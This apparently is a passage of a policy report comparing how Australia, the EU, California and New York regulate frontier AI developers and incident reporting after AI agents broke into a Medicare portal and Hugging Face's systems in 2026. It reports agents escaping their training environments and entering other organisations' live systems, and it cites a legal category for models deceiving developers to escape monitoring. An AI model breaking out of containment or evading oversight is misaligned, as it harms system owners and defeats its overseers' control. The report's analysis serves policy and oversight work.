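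A court would still have to decide which steps were reasonable, probably by looking at industry practice, as in a negligence case. The offence might not have covered the Medicare breach, because a court might not consider reading program files on a statistics website harmful enough. Walsh thought fines would not be enough for companies this wealthy and wanted the people who run them to be criminally liable.

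Others doubted that Australia could enforce the new duties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people qualified to test models and investigate incidents. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of a new national council on AI strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain by attracting companies to train their models there. A regulator could still threaten a foreign developer's Australian business, but it would depend on the developer for evidence about training done overseas. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the drafting.

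### Whether a reporting duty would have changed the outcome

If Australia had required developers to report such incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 26 days before it did so on 10 September. Services Australia was repairing the portal within four days of receiving the email, so at the same pace it would have started by about 19 August rather than 14 September. The main practical benefit would have been closing the flaw sooner, since anyone else who found it during those 26 days could have used it. There is no public evidence that anyone else did find it.

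The reporting duty would not have prevented the break-in or shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded it. The company found the incident only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to check its old records. A reporting duty on its own could make developers less willing to look for incidents. Rules on containing and monitoring agents during training would therefore probably have helped more in June.

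A reporting duty also depends on how the government receives reports. Writing to a security inbox was a poor way for OpenAI to warn a government about its own agent, especially when its chief executive was meeting one of the country's leaders that month. But an inbox that staff check once a day is a weakness regardless of who writes to it. The National Audit Office had separately found critical deficiencies in how Services Australia handled data-breach notifications, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. If reports took nine days to reach the officials responsible for AI and cyber security, a 72-hour deadline for developers would achieve much less than intended.

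### What one breach can prove

A developer's agent entered a government system, and the developer knew for about a month before telling anyone. No Australian law clearly required the developer to report this, which is enough to show a gap in the law. But a single case can't establish how often this happens or how developers would have behaved under a statute.

The breach is also weak evidence that Australia went wrong by dropping the mandatory guardrails. Parliament might not have passed them by June 2026, and none of the ten headings covered reporting incidents to government. The guardrails' requirements for testing and risk management might have made OpenAI more careful, but only if they had applied to an unreleased model being trained overseas. The breach is stronger evidence for duties to report incidents and to secure models before release, neither of which the guardrails clearly contained.

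Australia did roughly what people who think governments should wait for a proven gap in the law recommend. The gap that appeared caused little harm, and the government proposed a remedy within seven weeks of making the breach public. But the harm was small partly by luck, since the agent was looking for health statistics and happened to enter a portal that held no patient records. The government also learned of the gap only because OpenAI told it, and waiting for proof works badly if the companies that a new law would bind are the ones that hold the proof.

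The timing also bears on whether a legal threat is enough. Albanese had promised AI legislation in July, about a month before OpenAI recorded the breach, and the company still waited 29 days. But that threat was vague, because the July plan was mainly about data centres and copyright. OpenAI did more once the threat became specific. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry, where the company admitted that it had botched its handling of the breach (*OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, The Straits Times, 2026). It also promised to report future incidents immediately.

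Des Viranna, a consultant quoted in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, welcomed the promises but noted that they came "only when a parliament asked for them". Public embarrassment could have prompted them too. Other developers had no clearer duty to report, yet Anthropic and Meta disclosed their agents' break-ins much sooner than Google did.

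## Whether binding AI laws do better

Australia's six proposed duties are still a plan, so nobody can say how developers would behave under them. The European Union and California already have laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU and California laws applied when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, so the break-ins tested binding rules as well as voluntary ones.

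### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains that each provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the duties on model providers in place.

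California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher and counts any later fine-tuning towards it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. Most of the law's duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, shows that the amended Act copies much of SB 53 word for word.

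| | EU AI Act (most advanced models) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
| Safety documents | Risk assessments and technical documentation, mainly for the regulator | Public framework; public report with each new model; summaries of internal risks sent to the state every three months | Same as California, plus a statement of ownership at least every two years |
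| Reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

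SB 53 fills two of the gaps in general law. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state does not have to find a consumer who was misled. It also requires developers to send the state summaries that cover models they use only internally. But a developer can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith, and can propose its own schedule for the summaries.

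California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year earns in less than half an hour, so the fine would hardly affect its decisions. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Violating California's law may cost a developer more than the fine, because the law leaves other legal remedies intact and a victim suing for negligence might use the violation as evidence.

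The amendments to New York's Act removed its requirement for an annual independent audit, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its whistleblower protections and its fines of up to $30 million. In return, New York got a regulator that is better equipped than California's. It is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and charge large developers for its running costs.

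### A voluntary code with a statute behind it

The AI Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. It turns the Act's general duties into specific practices, including deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the kind of harm.

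A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. TechInformed, a technology news site, notes that a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

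Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and accused the rest of "overreach". No Chinese company was on the first list. The number of signatories is a poor guide to the code's importance. Kroet (2025) reported 26 at the start, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026 but only 21 by September. The eight firms that disappeared from the list were little known, and none of the large developers left.

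Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to comply with the Act, but by refusing it lost an easy way to prove that it does. In a purely voluntary system, refusing would have left Meta with no AI-specific rules to follow.

Developers of frontier models can't avoid the Act's duties by publishing the weights either. Meta released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026 without saying whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that genuinely open models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. But the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and a model that matches the best from OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly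 be one.

The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The companies did have a strong reason to sign, since they would otherwise have had to satisfy the same regulator without an agreed method. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that companies will accept strict terms in a code that no statute backs.

### What developers have published because of the laws

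Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that two days before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The approaching deadline is the obvious reason for the timing, but a company can write such a document without changing anything it does.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the older policy's promise to stop training unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. SB 53 did not prevent this. Even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, the law would only have required Anthropic to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

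SB 53 can therefore make a developer follow its current framework, but cannot stop the developer from weakening it. Developers also have a reason to promise as little as possible in the framework, because the state can enforce it. Large platforms similarly cut back their promises before the EU's disinformation code gained legal backing.

The duty to publish a report with each new model has more potential. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, so a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law. Anyone can notice a missing report, so the regulator needs to do little to enforce this duty.

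### How the laws handled the break-ins

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
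- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could plausibly have applied. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified either. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would generally not require a report until somebody was injured.

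Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 also counted a model acting on its own initiative as an incident if this increased the risk of critical harm, so it would have come closer to covering the break-in. New York copied SB 53's narrower definitions, and its 72-hour deadline will not apply to incidents that neither law covers.

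The EU also learned of the Hugging Face break-in late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that Europe found out from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But the Commission could then use powers that Australia and California lacked. Since 2 August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale, as well as impose fines.

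The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

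This is the best evidence so far that a statute adds something to voluntary disclosure. The companies had chosen what to share, and a regulator could tell them it was not enough. But the public has not seen the replies, so outsiders cannot judge how much more the Commission learned.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not fined either company.

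### Whether the AI Act reaches a model under test

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that the break-ins happened during such testing and are therefore outside the Commission's authority.

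The Commission could reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents did end up on other organisations' live systems. But neither company meant to test them there, and a court may think that "testing" implies a plan.

The other reply is that a developer selling an advanced model must assess its risks throughout the model's life, including during development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest if the developer later sold the model that broke out, or a closely related one. If the developer never releases the model, the exemption looks hard to overcome.

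If the lawyers are right, the EU has much the same gap as Australia, despite its far more detailed law. The gap would come from how legislators drafted the Act, and they could close it by adding a duty to contain models during development, as Australia has proposed. But the Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's first draft to a law in force, and amending it could also be slow.

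### Thin enforcement and low minimums

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of SB 53, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Employees could partly compensate by reporting problems, but SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only those whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

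Critics also expect developers to comply only on paper, because SB 53 does not require an outsider to check what they report about themselves. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. The state has since passed a law to accredit independent auditors, but developers do not have to hire one. Judging by Responsible Care, even compulsory audits might not help much without a demanding standard.

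Defenders of these laws accept that they are only a start. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it makes companies disclose information that legislators can use to write better laws later. The report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 did not collect any evidence on the best-known incident of its first year.

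The cost to smaller firms is a weaker objection to the American laws. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue below $500 million does not need a framework. It must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The objection is stronger in Europe, where even small providers of general-purpose models have documentation duties. The disappearance of eight small firms from the EU code's list is weak evidence for it, though, since some may not have been model developers.

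Dangerous models can also fall below a high threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a later model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could be more capable than one above that threshold today. New York's original Act also covered models trained through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, but the amendments removed that coverage. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

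The most damaging objection to binding duties is that the laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Winshell (2025) says in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

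Binding law therefore probably adds little for the leading developers for now. It may have a larger effect on Mistral AI and IBM, which were missing from METR's list of published frameworks but have signed the EU code. If either sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, the AI Act will require much of what the company promised at Seoul. In addition, a developer that stopped publishing any framework would now be breaking the law.

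### What happens if Washington overrides the states

In September 2026, the US Senate failed to pass a requirement for safety reviews of frontier models, and the White House obtained its voluntary accord. With a federal statute unlikely, most of the regulatory threat to American developers came from the states. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, embedded auditors, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The order may have given Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to announce embedded evaluators that autumn.

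The federal government has been trying to weaken that threat. In late 2025 the White House issued an order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The department now has a task force that targets California's laws, among others. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House has also urged Congress to preempt state AI laws with federal law. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

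Preemption would do more than cancel the existing duties. Suppose a safety mandate would cost a developer $100 million, and that each of five states has a 20 per cent chance of passing one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one state acts is

1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67%.

The developer would then pay up to $67 million to remove the threat. If Congress preempted the states and had only a 10 per cent chance of passing its own mandate, the developer would pay at most $10 million. But states copy one another, so their chances are not independent and the drop in what the developer would pay would be smaller. Illinois, for example, has passed a law similar to those in California and New York.

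The effect of preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute with a wider definition of an incident and larger fines could protect the public better than SB 53 and spare developers from complying with several state laws. Preemption without binding federal duties would leave the United States with voluntary promises and general law, and little prospect of anything else if companies broke those promises.

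### How to compare statutes with promises

Researchers could best test the effect of these laws by comparing what the same company does when a law applies and when it does not. A simple comparison of developers before and after the laws would be misleading, because the break-ins, the lawsuits and the accord also changed their incentives in 2026. Comparing companies inside and outside the laws would be hard, since nearly every leading Western developer sells in Europe and California.

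In one such test, researchers could compare how quickly each developer tells a government about incidents the law covers and about similar ones just below the threshold. If a developer reports both equally quickly, the law is adding little, but if it reports the covered incidents within days and doesn't report the others, the law is prompting the reports.

The reporting deadlines provide another test. Since January 2026, California has given developers 15 days to report safety incidents. Starting in January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. If developers tended to report just before the 15-day deadline in 2026 and just before the 72-hour deadline in 2027, the deadlines would probably be the cause. California keeps individual reports confidential, but from 2027 it must publish combined figures every year, and these could include reporting times.

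Researchers could measure the gap between each frontier model's release and its safety report from 2024 to the end of 2028, since both dates are public. They could also track practices that no law requires, such as rewards for outsiders who find flaws. If reports became prompt after January 2026 while the other practices stayed the same, SB 53 would probably be the reason. If both improved together, reputation or fear of lawsuits would be a better explanation.

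None of this would measure catastrophes, which are too rare to count over a few years. The nearest substitute is the share of serious incidents that outsiders discover before the developer reports them. That share should fall if a statute works, but a fall is evidence that it works only if evaluators, journalists and victims keep looking as hard as they did in 2026.

Congress might also create a test by accident if it preempted SB 53 without replacing it. Researchers could then see whether developers kept publishing on time once they no longer had to. Two years would probably be long enough, provided that in that time at least one developer fell behind a rival and could gain by cutting corners.
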